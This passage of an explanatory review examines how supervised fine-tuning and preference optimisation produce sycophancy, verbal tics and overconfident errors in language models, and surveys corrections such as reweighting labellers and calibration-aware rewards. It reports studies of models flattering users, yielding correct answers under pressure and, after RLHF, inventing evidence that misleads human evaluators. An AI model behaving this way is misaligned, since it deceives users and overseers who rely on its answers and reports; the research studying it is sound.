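OpenAI describes a loop that can carry such a habit from one model to the next. A reward favours a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain a verbal tic. The model then uses the tic more often in the answers it writes during training. Developers reuse some of those answers as SFT examples, which makes the tic even more likely. A search of the SFT data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 launched without the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did.

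OpenAI doesn't say how much of that increase came from the SFT examples. The rent-or-buy example shows how such a loop could amplify a bias. At β = 1, RLHF moves an evenly split model to 60% X, and moves a model that starts at 60% to 69%. If developers train each new SFT model on a random sample of the previous model's answers, the third generation will reach 77%. Each round multiplies the odds of X by 1.5, so three rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 1/3.

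Correcting the reward after the first round would stop this growth, but the next SFT model would still copy the 60%. If developers had trained that model on best-of-four winners from the original model, it would copy 94%.

SFT and RLHF are hard to compare in real pipelines because SFT data can include earlier models' output. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI describes its SFT examples as ideal responses "written by humans or existing models". Existing models have usually been through preference optimisation, so a skew that appears after SFT may have come from the reward used to train an earlier model.

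The problem affects the strongest recent argument that preference data are not the main source of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, after each stage of training. They measured how often each model gave up a correct answer under pressure, shared the user's opinions, and flattered or indulged the user in personal matters. In all nine combinations of model and test, the sycophancy score after SFT was at least 92% of the score after DPO or a similar method. Preference optimisation raised sycophancy in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

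The 92% figure somewhat overstates preference optimisation's contribution to sycophancy. In the opinion test, a neutral model would side with users half the time. Tülu 3 scored 72% after pretraining, 84.8% after SFT and 92.0% after DPO, so about 83% of its final distance from neutral was present before DPO, and part of that came from pretraining. On the test of pressure, all three SFT models were less sycophantic than their pretrained versions, so SFT can't have been the original source of sycophancy there.

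A larger difficulty, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge, is that a sizeable part of the SFT data was written by other companies' models that had already been through preference optimisation. Sycophancy learned during SFT could therefore have come indirectly from RLHF. The researchers' evidence shows the stage at which these three models became sycophantic, but it can't rule out human preferences as an earlier cause.

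Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that every pretrained model they tested already shifted its answer towards a claim in the prompt, and shifted further when the claim was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable source. But the models rarely dropped a correct answer after a simple "I don't think that's right" before SFT and preference optimisation, and every later version did so more often.

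Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found more yielding in pretrained models than Yao and colleagues did. Huang and Cai studied 741 checkpoints, or saved versions, from 30 lines of open models. In most lines, the models abandoned a verdict under pressure before SFT began. The set-up may explain the difference, because Huang and Cai supplied the model's first verdict on a moral question, whereas Yao and colleagues' models defended their own correct answers. Pretraining can also include chatbot data, and in OLMo 3, yielding to an opposing opinion rose sharply when the developers added instruction data late in pretraining.

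Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can also greatly change which of a user's mistakes a model accepts while barely moving its overall sycophancy score. Huang and Cai tested how well an earlier checkpoint could predict which questions a finished model would yield on most under pressure, beyond what its answers without pressure predicted. For the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, using the checkpoint after DPO removed 85% of the remaining prediction error. Using a model that other developers had trained from the same pretrained base removed only 19%.

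## Which method produces more confident error?

Adding RLHF or another kind of preference optimisation to an SFT model usually makes its wrong answers more confident. The evidence for this is fairly good when confidence is measured by the model's internal probabilities or by how persuasive its errors are. The evidence is mixed when the model is asked how confident it is, because SFT models also overstate their confidence.

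### Three senses of confidence

A model's internal probability is the chance it assigns to the words of its own answer. Its stated confidence is the figure it gives when a user asks how sure it is. Persuasive wording is a matter of tone, so "The treaty dates from 1648" sounds more certain than "I think it was 1648". The three often don't match. For example, a model may give "1648" a probability of only 0.4, with the rest spread over other years, and still write the date without a hedge because its training examples contained no hedges.

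For internal probabilities and stated confidence, the usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) · |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident in 60 of its answers and gets 42 of them (70%) right. It is 55% confident in the other 40 and gets 20 of them (50%) right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14. A perfectly calibrated model would score 0.

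A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. ECE can also fall just because accuracy rises. A model that assigns 100% confidence to every answer has an ECE equal to its error rate, so any training that improves its accuracy lowers its ECE. Many researchers therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

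Wording has no standard score. Researchers count hedges, or measure how often people accept wrong answers.

### How SFT can teach a model to guess

Suppose a prompt asks who founded a small town, and a labeller who grew up there writes the right name. SFT trains the model to produce that name even if it never learned it in pretraining. The model may memorise this one fact, but it may also learn to answer such questions with a definite name whether or not it knows the right one. This would lead it to hallucinate, which means presenting a plausible falsehood as fact. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, credit this conjecture to sources including a 2023 talk by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI.

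To test the idea, they first identified which facts a model could already recall. They asked PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, each question with ten different sets of examples in the prompt, and sampled its answers repeatedly. They counted a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

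The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, and its test accuracy fell roughly in proportion to how many unknown facts it had learned. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of questions about well-known facts correctly when training stopped at its best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data. A model trained for 50 passes on well-known facts instead answered 98.4% correctly.

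Few developers would run SFT for 50 passes, and the unknown facts did almost no harm when training stopped early. Gekhman and colleagues also used accuracy as a proxy for hallucination. Accuracy could drop because the model recalls facts less well or because it has learned to guess, and the drop doesn't show how confident the model was. A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), cites a more specific symptom: after a model learns a new fact, the words of the answer become more likely even in unrelated contexts.

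Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the guessing habit more directly by fine-tuning three versions of Llama 2 7B on trivia questions. The first version was trained on the right answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on as many "I don't know" examples as the second, but the researchers assigned them without regard to familiarity, and its "I don't know" answers were unrelated to what it knew.

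SFT can teach a model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information, but only if the examples match what that particular model has learned. Human labellers don't have access to that when they write answers, and neither do the other language models that now write most SFT examples.

### Why reinforcement learning could do better

Reinforcement learning scores the model's own answers, so nobody has to work out beforehand which questions the model can answer correctly. If "I don't know" gets a higher reward than a wrong answer, the model can learn from its mistakes when to give that response instead of guessing.

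Whether reinforcement learning produces confident errors depends on how answers are scored. Kang and colleagues trained one model with 2 points for a right answer and −3 for either a wrong answer or an abstention. Guessing could never score worse than abstaining, so the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. They trained a second model with the same scores for answers but 0 points for abstaining. A guess with probability p of being right was then worth 2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3 points on average, which is positive only when p is above 60%. This model abstained more often as the questions became less familiar.

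Most tests of language models use scoring that encourages guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Suppose a model is 30% sure of an answer. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none, guessing is worth 0.3 points on average and abstaining is worth 0. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing is worth 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points on average, so abstaining is better.

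Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model the penalty in the question itself. If the penalty is t/(1 − t) points, a guess is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right exceeds t:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0 exactly when p > t

A confidence threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer, and a threshold of 90% requires 9. The argument rests on this calculation and the survey of benchmarks, not on a training experiment. But reinforcement learning on checkable answers also usually gives one point for a right answer and none otherwise, so the incentive to guess applies in training as well as testing.

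Kang and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on longer texts. An automatic fact-checker added 2 points for each true claim in an answer and subtracted 3 for each false one, and reward models learned to predict these scores. The table gives the average share of claims that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then RL with a standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
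| SFT, then RL with a cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The standard reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which included many true facts that the reward model could not verify, so it learned to score unfamiliar claims high. SFT on unknown facts similarly teaches a model to make such claims. The cautious reward model learned from answers by the same pretrained model it was built on. Those answers were usually wrong on unfamiliar topics, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores.

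This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce fewer false claims than SFT, although the reinforcement learning models had more training in total. However, their reward came from a fact-checker rather than from people's preferences, which ordinary RLHF uses.

### Do labellers and reward models penalise doubt?

People choosing between answers seem to penalize an admission of ignorance more than a false statement. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate answers from 1 to 5 and another group mark specific errors. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's rating more than any other fault, and factual errors lowered it much less. A labeller may well treat "I don't know" as a refusal, though the two aren't quite the same.

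The same researchers had models write in an assertive or a cautious tone and compared crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks. The crowdworkers missed some factual errors in every style, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, when they contained fewer. Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality, but good answers may also sound more assertive, so this doesn't show which caused the other.

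Labellers may be biased against doubt rather than in favour of certainty. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) compares answers from preference datasets, some with phrases that strengthen a claim, some with phrases that weaken it, and some plain answers with neither. Labellers chose plain answers 9% more often than strengthened ones. They chose weakened answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than strengthened ones. Reward models also gave lower scores to expressions of uncertainty.

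Strong optimisation can amplify even a small preference. If raters choose a hedged answer over an equally good plain one 46% of the time, and the reference model hedges in half its answers, full optimisation at β = 0.1 would reduce hedging to 17% of answers.

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how reward models respond to stated confidence. They took pairs of identical answers and added a high confidence score out of ten to one and a low score to the other. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, even when labellers had rejected the answer. Preference datasets rarely contain such scores, so the reward models probably didn't learn this from examples. They may have generalised from labellers' dislike of hedging, or a low score may resemble a bad review of the answer.

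Labellers can also share a mistaken belief. If most of them choose a false answer, strong optimisation can make the model almost certain to give that answer, just as it does with a preference for buying over renting.

### Internal probabilities after each stage

GPT-4 showed an early sign of the problem in 2023. In OpenAI's plots of its calibration on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, the pretrained model was well calibrated, but the finished model was much less so. The plots don't include the model after SFT but before RLHF, so they can't show how much of the change came from SFT.

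In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 on 22,267 factual questions after each training stage. They counted an answer as highly confident if its tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The last column of the table can be calculated from the other two.

| Stage | Highly confident and right | Highly confident and wrong | Share of highly confident answers that were wrong |
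|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

SFT quadrupled the number of confident errors, but about three-quarters of the total increase came after SFT. Confident right answers also became much more common, which is consistent with a general sharpening of the model's probabilities. An error share above 5% in the last column doesn't by itself prove overconfidence, because a three-token answer with an average probability of 0.95 per token has a total probability of only 0.86.

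The exact figures are not very reliable. Different tables in the paper list 23, 38 and 63 confident errors for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on the same questions, and the tables are inconsistent on whether instruction tuning raised or lowered accuracy. The direction is more reliable because a separate measure, the entropy of the answer's first word, also fell at every stage.

Part of the effect comes from how the question is presented. When Huang and colleagues gave three finished models the questions as plain text instead of in a chat format, confident errors fell by 47% to 83%. The researchers conclude that changes to the model's weights explain most of the overconfidence, but by their counts, 15% to 51% of the increase over the pretrained models remained without the chat format. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a related finding that chatbots are more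 confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it.

A comparison of stages can't separate the effect of the training method from that of the data, because each stage uses different examples. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained copies of Qwen3 4B with three methods on the same data. The data covered seven benchmarks and included questions asking whether an answer was correct. For open-ended tasks, they measured the model's confidence by the probability it assigned to "Yes" when asked if its answer was right.

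| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |

SFT was clearly the best calibrated. As with opinions, it trains the model to give each answer as often as it appears in the data, whereas under RLHF the model gets the highest average reward by always giving the most common answer.

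Xie and colleagues write that DPO and GRPO damaged the model's confidence, but both methods lowered its ECE, largely because accuracy rose. Only DPO made the model worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Their starting model had already gone through reinforcement learning, so the experiment is stronger evidence that SFT can repair overconfidence than that the other methods cause it. They also tested the models on the kinds of task they were trained on, which gave SFT a good chance to learn the right frequencies.

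*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) reports that the same ranking holds on tasks outside the training data. GRPO gained more accuracy than SFT but stayed overconfident. The paper attributes this to the original model, which already gave its final choice a very high probability in nearly every sampled answer. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the model produces, so it had almost no well-calibrated answers to reward.

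However, *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that SFT can make calibration significantly worse, and suggests that this happens when the test questions differ from the fine-tuning data. Smoothing, which trains the model towards slightly less than full certainty, reduced the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The explanation also fits Tülu 3's SFT stage, because a broad collection of chat examples gives the model little information about how often it is right on obscure trivia. SFT can thus reduce overconfidence when the training questions resemble the test questions, but ordinary instruction tuning often increases it. In the experiments that compared them directly, DPO and reinforcement learning left the model more overconfident than SFT did.

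### Stated confidence

Models trained with RLHF give higher confidence ratings than the SFT models they started from. Leng and colleagues prompted two pairs of models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after each answer. The SFT models' scores varied fairly widely, while those of the versions trained with PPO or DPO were almost always high.

In experiments by Leng and colleagues, RLHF with PPO did not consistently make calibration worse than SFT, although they write that it did. They tested Llama 3 8B on six datasets, with and without written reasoning, and expected calibration error (lower is better) was lower after PPO than after SFT in nine of the 12 cases. For Mistral 7B, the error barely changed.

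The results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, suggest why. With written reasoning, the SFT version of Llama got 55% of the problems right and had an ECE of 0.44. After PPO, it got 74% right and had an ECE of 0.26. Both ECE figures are close to the model's error rate, as they would be if it claimed near-certainty every time. After PPO, the model had fewer overconfident errors because it got fewer problems wrong, but its stated confidence still barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52 compared with 0.51 after SFT.

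Reinforcement learning on checkable answers can have a similar effect. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reports training the pretrained Qwen2.5 7B on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, with one point for a right answer. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63%, and the ECE of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, almost exactly the error rate. The AUROC was 0.50 in both settings, so the model's stated confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

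### Persuasive wording

According to *Relying on the Unreliable*, models trained with RLHF used more phrases that strengthen a claim than phrases that weaken it, while pretrained and instruction-tuned models used more phrases that weaken it.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used SFT to train Llama 2 7B to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice, then trained it further with PPO. Thirty-five people had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right. The models' accuracy hardly improved with PPO, but people accepted more of the wrong answers. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after PPO, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with a reward model fitted to judgements of such arguments, and from 46.7% to 70.2% with a general reward model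 fitted to Chatbot Arena votes.

The evaluators commented that, after RLHF, the model selected or invented evidence from the passage and made consistent but untrue arguments for its choice. In a programming version of the experiment, evaluators' acceptance of wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The reward in that version came from the two simplest tests for each program, which the researchers used to imitate human checking.

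This study is still the most direct comparison of SFT and RLHF on persuasive error, because the same people judged models from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Its models were small and are now old, and the tight time limits probably led people to accept more false arguments than they would have with an hour to read the passage.

Newer models still rarely signal a wrong answer. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged in 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. A hedge was a weak warning, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. When a question left out information needed to answer it, the models stated an assumption or pointed out the gap in only 27 of 471 attempted answers. These results don't compare training methods, so they can't show whether preference data are the cause.

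### Rewards that score confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the reward so that it no longer favours claiming certainty. The model gives both an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1. Write c = 1 if the answer is right and c = 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

c − (q − c)²

The second term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that claims full certainty scores 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.4 on average, the same as it would by guessing under a one-point penalty for wrong answers. If it claims 30%, it scores 0.3 × 0.51 + 0.7 × (−0.09) = 0.09. In general, the model scores highest when it states the true probability p, which gives an average of p². Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

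Not every scoring rule has both properties. A logarithmic score also rewards honest confidence, but its penalties have no limit. An answer with a 30% chance of being right and an honest stated confidence of 30% would earn about −0.31 in total. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0.

On HotpotQA, ECE was 0.03 with the Brier reward and 0.37 with the ordinary reward, while accuracy was nearly the same (62% and 63%). On the six other datasets, ECE was 0.21 with the Brier reward and 0.46 with the ordinary reward. This is a large improvement, but an average gap of 21 percentage points between confidence and accuracy is still far from good calibration on unfamiliar tasks.

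The Brier reward requires a known right answer, which most preference data lack. Leng and colleagues propose a substitute that uses the reward model. They remove the stated confidence s from the answer, score the rest, and compare that score r with a running average r̄ of recent scores:

adjusted reward = r + 2(r − r̄)(s − 0.5)

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores 1 above the average gains 0.8, while one that scores 1 below it loses 0.8. For Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA without written reasoning, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.17 under ordinary PPO to 0.05, with no loss of accuracy. But the method relies on the reward model's scores, so if the reward model scores a popular misconception highly, the method will teach the language model to state high confidence in it.

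Huang and colleagues modify DPO so that a comparison stops affecting the model once the gap between the chosen and rejected answers reaches a ceiling, which is lower when the reference model was unsure. After eight passes through the data, this reduced Mistral 7B's confident errors by 35% compared with ordinary DPO. After one pass the reduction was only 2.4%, so the change would matter little in a short training run. Xie and colleagues instead recommend a short round of SFT after reinforcement learning, using correct answers that the model itself wrote.

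These remedies can only calibrate a model against the standard used to label the data, so they would not correct the skew from an unrepresentative pool of labellers.

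## How can biased feedback be detected and corrected, and what do the corrections cost?

A developer can look for bias, and try to correct it, in the labels, the reward model or the finished language model. The most direct test is to have outsiders label the same answers, because agreement within a pool can't reveal a skew that its labellers share. If 400 people from the population and 400 from the pool compared X and Y, the shares preferring X would differ by about 15 points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

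### Finding a skew

A simple first check is to count how often a trait appears only in the chosen answer and how often only in the rejected one. Bharadwaj and colleagues found labellers' preference for lists this way, then tested whether reward models shared that preference by using pairs of answers that differed mainly in one trait. A single count over a whole dataset can miss large differences within it. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues split their comparisons by how much was at stake for the user, the preference for agreeable answers rose from 7.8 points at low stakes to 16.3 at high stakes in Chatbot Arena, but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data. They recommend auditing such subsets separately and rebalancing those where users most need correction.

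Another approach is to compare a reward model before and after it trains on a dataset. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, did this with a small open reward model and Anthropic's helpful and harmless data. GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer for 19 traits, and the researchers fitted a regression to the scores:

score = constant for the pair + c₁t₁ + c₂t₂ + … + c₁₉t₁₉

Each t is 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, and each coefficient c estimates how much reward the trait earns. Training on the dataset raised the coefficient for harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered the one for eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. The reward for eloquence therefore came from earlier training, which an audit of only the finished model would not have shown.

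The same comparison shows how much a reward model fails to learn. Training raised its agreement with the labellers from 57% to 74% of pairs. Of the 26% of pairs on which it still disagreed with them, it had also disagreed before training on most (18% of all pairs) and had agreed on the rest (8%). GPT-4 Turbo also disagreed with the labellers on most of the pairs in that 18%. Revel and colleagues attribute part of the problem to noisy labels, which is plausible because Anthropic's own researchers often disagreed with its workers. But the two models could share a bias, so their agreement doesn't prove that the labellers were wrong.

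Comparing labels across groups requires a record of who made each choice, and few datasets have one. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's reports on its Gemini models did not state how much preference data the company had collected or whether it had filtered that data. One report mentioned diversity of gender, age and ethnicity for "certain" data but did not make clear whether this included preference data. The effects of working conditions are even harder to audit because, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, public datasets often include timestamps but rarely record a labeller's workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

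Testing the language model after each training stage can show where a behaviour appeared, but only if the tests measure that behaviour. OpenAI's tests of its April 2025 update missed the flattery because they didn't measure it. Testing too early can also understate an effect. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' experiment with AI judges, the gap in undeserved agreement between models trained on opposite guidelines was 0.34 percentage points after 10 training steps and 2.95 after 1,000. It was still growing when training ended.

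### Reweighting the labellers

If a developer knows which groups the labellers belong to, the simplest correction is to count some labels more than others. In the running example, group A makes up 80% of the pool but half the population, so its labels get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. Group B's labels get 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Group A prefers X 70% of the time and group B 20%, so the weighted share for X is

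0.8 × 0.625 × 70% + 0.2 × 2.5 × 20% = 45%

The reward gap changes from +0.41 to −0.20, and the reward model now ranks Y first, as the population does. RLHF at β = 0.1 would then give X 12% of the time instead of 98%. Reweighting changes which option the model favours, but the model still gives that option in the large majority of cases. Preventing this requires weaker optimisation, or a penalty designed to match the labellers' split.

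Unequal weights also make the data less informative. With these weights, 1,000 comparisons are about as informative as 640 from a balanced pool. If group B supplied only 2% of the labels, each of its labels would need a weight of 25, and the 1,000 comparisons would be about as informative as 78 from a balanced pool.

A larger difficulty is that the people recruited from a group may not be typical of it, and weighting by group cannot correct this. If the members of group B who sign up for labelling work preferred X 35% of the time instead of 20%, the weighted share would be 52.5%, and X would still come first.

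Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested reweighting on PRISM, whose 1,394 usable labellers had given details such as age, religion and education. They borrowed a method for choosing citizens' assemblies, which draws a panel by lottery from those that match the US population on seven traits. They trained one model on feedback from a single panel of 145 people, and another on everyone's feedback, weighting each person by their chance of being drawn. In both schemes, a labeller who made many comparisons had no more total influence than an equally weighted labeller who made few.

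The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and had GPT-5.2 judge the answers against 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on. The reweighted model beat the unweighted one in only 52.0% of comparisons. The panel's model, trained on about a tenth of the pairs, beat the unweighted one in 61.8%.

Representativeness may not explain the panel's success. Sana and colleagues prove that the weighted objective equals the panel objective averaged over all possible panels, so both schemes have the same demographic target. They drew only one panel, which may have been lucky. Only 56 of its 145 members were in PRISM's US sample, yet the panel's model also beat one trained on PRISM's own representative American subset, in 57.6% of comparisons. Training went through the panel's pairs about 20 times, compared with twice for the full dataset. The models ranked in the same order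 when the researchers shortened training to make the size of the updates similar, but that doesn't rule out a lucky draw. The results are encouraging for small, carefully chosen pools, but they are weak evidence for reweighting an existing pool.

### Rebalancing and filtering example answers

Reweighting is more predictable in SFT. If 600 of 1,000 example answers recommend buying, a developer can give those a weight of 0.75 and the other 400 a weight of 1.375. The average loss becomes

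loss = −0.45 log p − 0.55 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.45. A model that samples from its own probabilities would then recommend buying 45% of the time. Deleting 273 of the 600 answers would have the same effect on the split, but would also remove whatever else those answers taught.

Correcting only one stage leaves the skew from the other, and correcting both can overshoot. The table gives the share of X after RLHF in the ideal case.

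| Example answers | Comparisons | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% X | 60% X | 69% | 99% |
| 60% X | Reweighted to 45% | 55% | 17% |
| Rebalanced to 45% | 60% X | 55% | 98% |
| Rebalanced to 45% | Reweighted to 45% | 40% | 10% |

Even at β = 1, correcting both stages gives 40% instead of 45%, because the population's slight preference for Y is counted in both stages. At β = 0.1, the SFT correction has little effect. A developer who wants the final model to match the population has to choose the two corrections together, or finish with another round of SFT on balanced examples.

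Filtering works best for traits a program can count. Removing every example that mentions goblins is easy, but no list of words identifies a political lean or a habit of flattery. Such traits can also pass from one model to another through answers about mathematics, as the experiments with opinion surveys showed on a small scale. Rejection sampling doesn't avoid the problem either, because it copies the reward model's preferences.

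Developers can also add examples that demonstrate the desired behaviour. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, describe how Wei and colleagues wrote synthetic examples in which the right answer stayed the same whatever the user believed. SFT on these examples lowered sycophancy by an average of 20% across four Google models on questions of the same kind, but didn't help on two other tests, about politics and philosophy. The models seem to have learned how to handle one type of question more than a general habit of answering independently of the user's beliefs.

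### Keeping the disagreement

All the corrections so far still produce one preference for everybody. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, replaces an answer's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the reward model outputs an average μ and a spread σ for each answer, and the chance that answer a beats answer b is

P(a beats b) = Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(σₐ² + σ_b²))

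where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large σ suggests that people disagree about the answer, or that they followed different instructions. The method needs no record of who the labellers were, but it does need many comparisons of related answers. One pair is not enough: a 60% preference for X fits an average gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1, and equally well a gap of 2.5 with a spread of 10.

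The spread can serve as an audit. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between answers:

r² = variance of μ / (variance of μ + average of σ²)

On Anthropic's data, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels, 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 for the two sets combined. A low r² can mean that the reward model's input is missing something, but it doesn't identify what is missing. Careless labelling would also lower r².

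Training can also use the spread. The researchers tried a cautious scoring rule that rated each answer near the bottom of its range instead of at its average, which penalises answers that some labellers would strongly reject. With this rule and another version of the method, the harmful answer scored higher in 13.4% of jailbreaks, compared with 25.1% for an ordinary reward model. Agreement with labellers on helpfulness was lower, at 66.2% compared with 68.2%. The cautious rule produced the gain, since without it the new model did worse on jailbreaks than the ordinary one, at 32.1%. On contested questions, the rule would favour bland answers. If half of people score a case for buying at 2 and half at −1, its average is 0.5, but the rule would prefer a vague answer that everyone scores at 0.

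Another way to keep the disagreement is to fit a separate reward model for each group. In the running example, RLHF at β = 0.1 would then show group A almost only X and group B almost only Y. About 75% of people would get the answer they prefer, compared with 54% under the single reweighted model. The drawback is that each group would rarely see the other side's case, and the 30% of group A who prefer Y would almost never get it. Each reward model would also have less data to learn from, since only 200 of 1,000 comparisons from the skewed pool would come from group B.

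### Personalised rewards

Taken to its limit, this approach gives each user a separate reward. Few people would label enough answers to train a reward model from nothing, so researchers share most of it between users. The method in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) learns a small set of reward components V₁ to V_K from everyone's comparisons and gives labeller n a personal mixture of them:

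rₙ(x, y) = wₙ₁V₁(x, y) + … + wₙ_K V_K(x, y)

The weights are never negative and add up to 1. If one component rewarded financial security and another rewarded flexibility, a new user's comparisons would only have to determine the balance between them. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (2026) reports that about 50 examples were enough to adapt a shared reward model so that it could steer a language model towards a target preference. It also describes using such a reward for best-of-N selection from one language model that serves everybody, which takes fewer resources.

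Fifty comparisons would cost at least $50 per person at the going rate for hired labellers. Users could provide them for free through ordinary clicks, but the GPT-4o update showed that learning from clicks is risky.

It is hard to tell how well reward models can predict individual tastes. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 2,830 questions, each from a different user. Each question has two answers, one that meets the user's own criteria and one designed to avoid them. The best reward model, Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly 72% to 76% of the time, depending on the topic. Five models trained with personalised methods scored between 49% and 68%, where guessing would give 50%.

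These scores are weaker evidence about personalisation than they seem, because the main test gave the reward models no information about the user. Anything above 50% had to come from general quality, and human reviewers rated the chosen answers as more helpful, at about 4.9 out of 5 compared with 4.3 to 4.6 for the rejected ones. The benchmark also has only one question per user, so it can't test whether a model learns from someone's repeated choices. More information about a user helps only if the reward model can identify what is relevant. Ma and colleagues found that pasting in a user's past questions lowered accuracy, while first converting them into a list of likely criteria recovered the loss and often improved on the original score.

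Personalisation also gives a model more opportunities to tell people what they want to hear. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, user profiles raised undeserved agreement by about 7 percentage points, or by 2 to 4 points when a long conversation separated the profile from the question. The profiles had little effect when they described somebody else, which suggests that the models were responding to the match between profile and user and not just to the extra text.

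Other studies find that the effect depends on the model and the situation. Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine leading models in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* and found that personalisation generally increased emotional validation. Personalised models challenged the user's assumptions more when giving advice, but abandoned their positions more often when acting as a social peer. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), stored user profiles were associated with more agreement, except in GPT-5.1.

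All three studies put information about the user in the prompt rather than training on a personal reward. A reward fitted to one person's approval might have a stronger effect, because agreeing with that person would raise the score directly. One possible compromise is to personalise tone and level of detail but not factual claims. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly suggest withholding user profiles when a task calls for correction.

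### Counter-examples for the reward model

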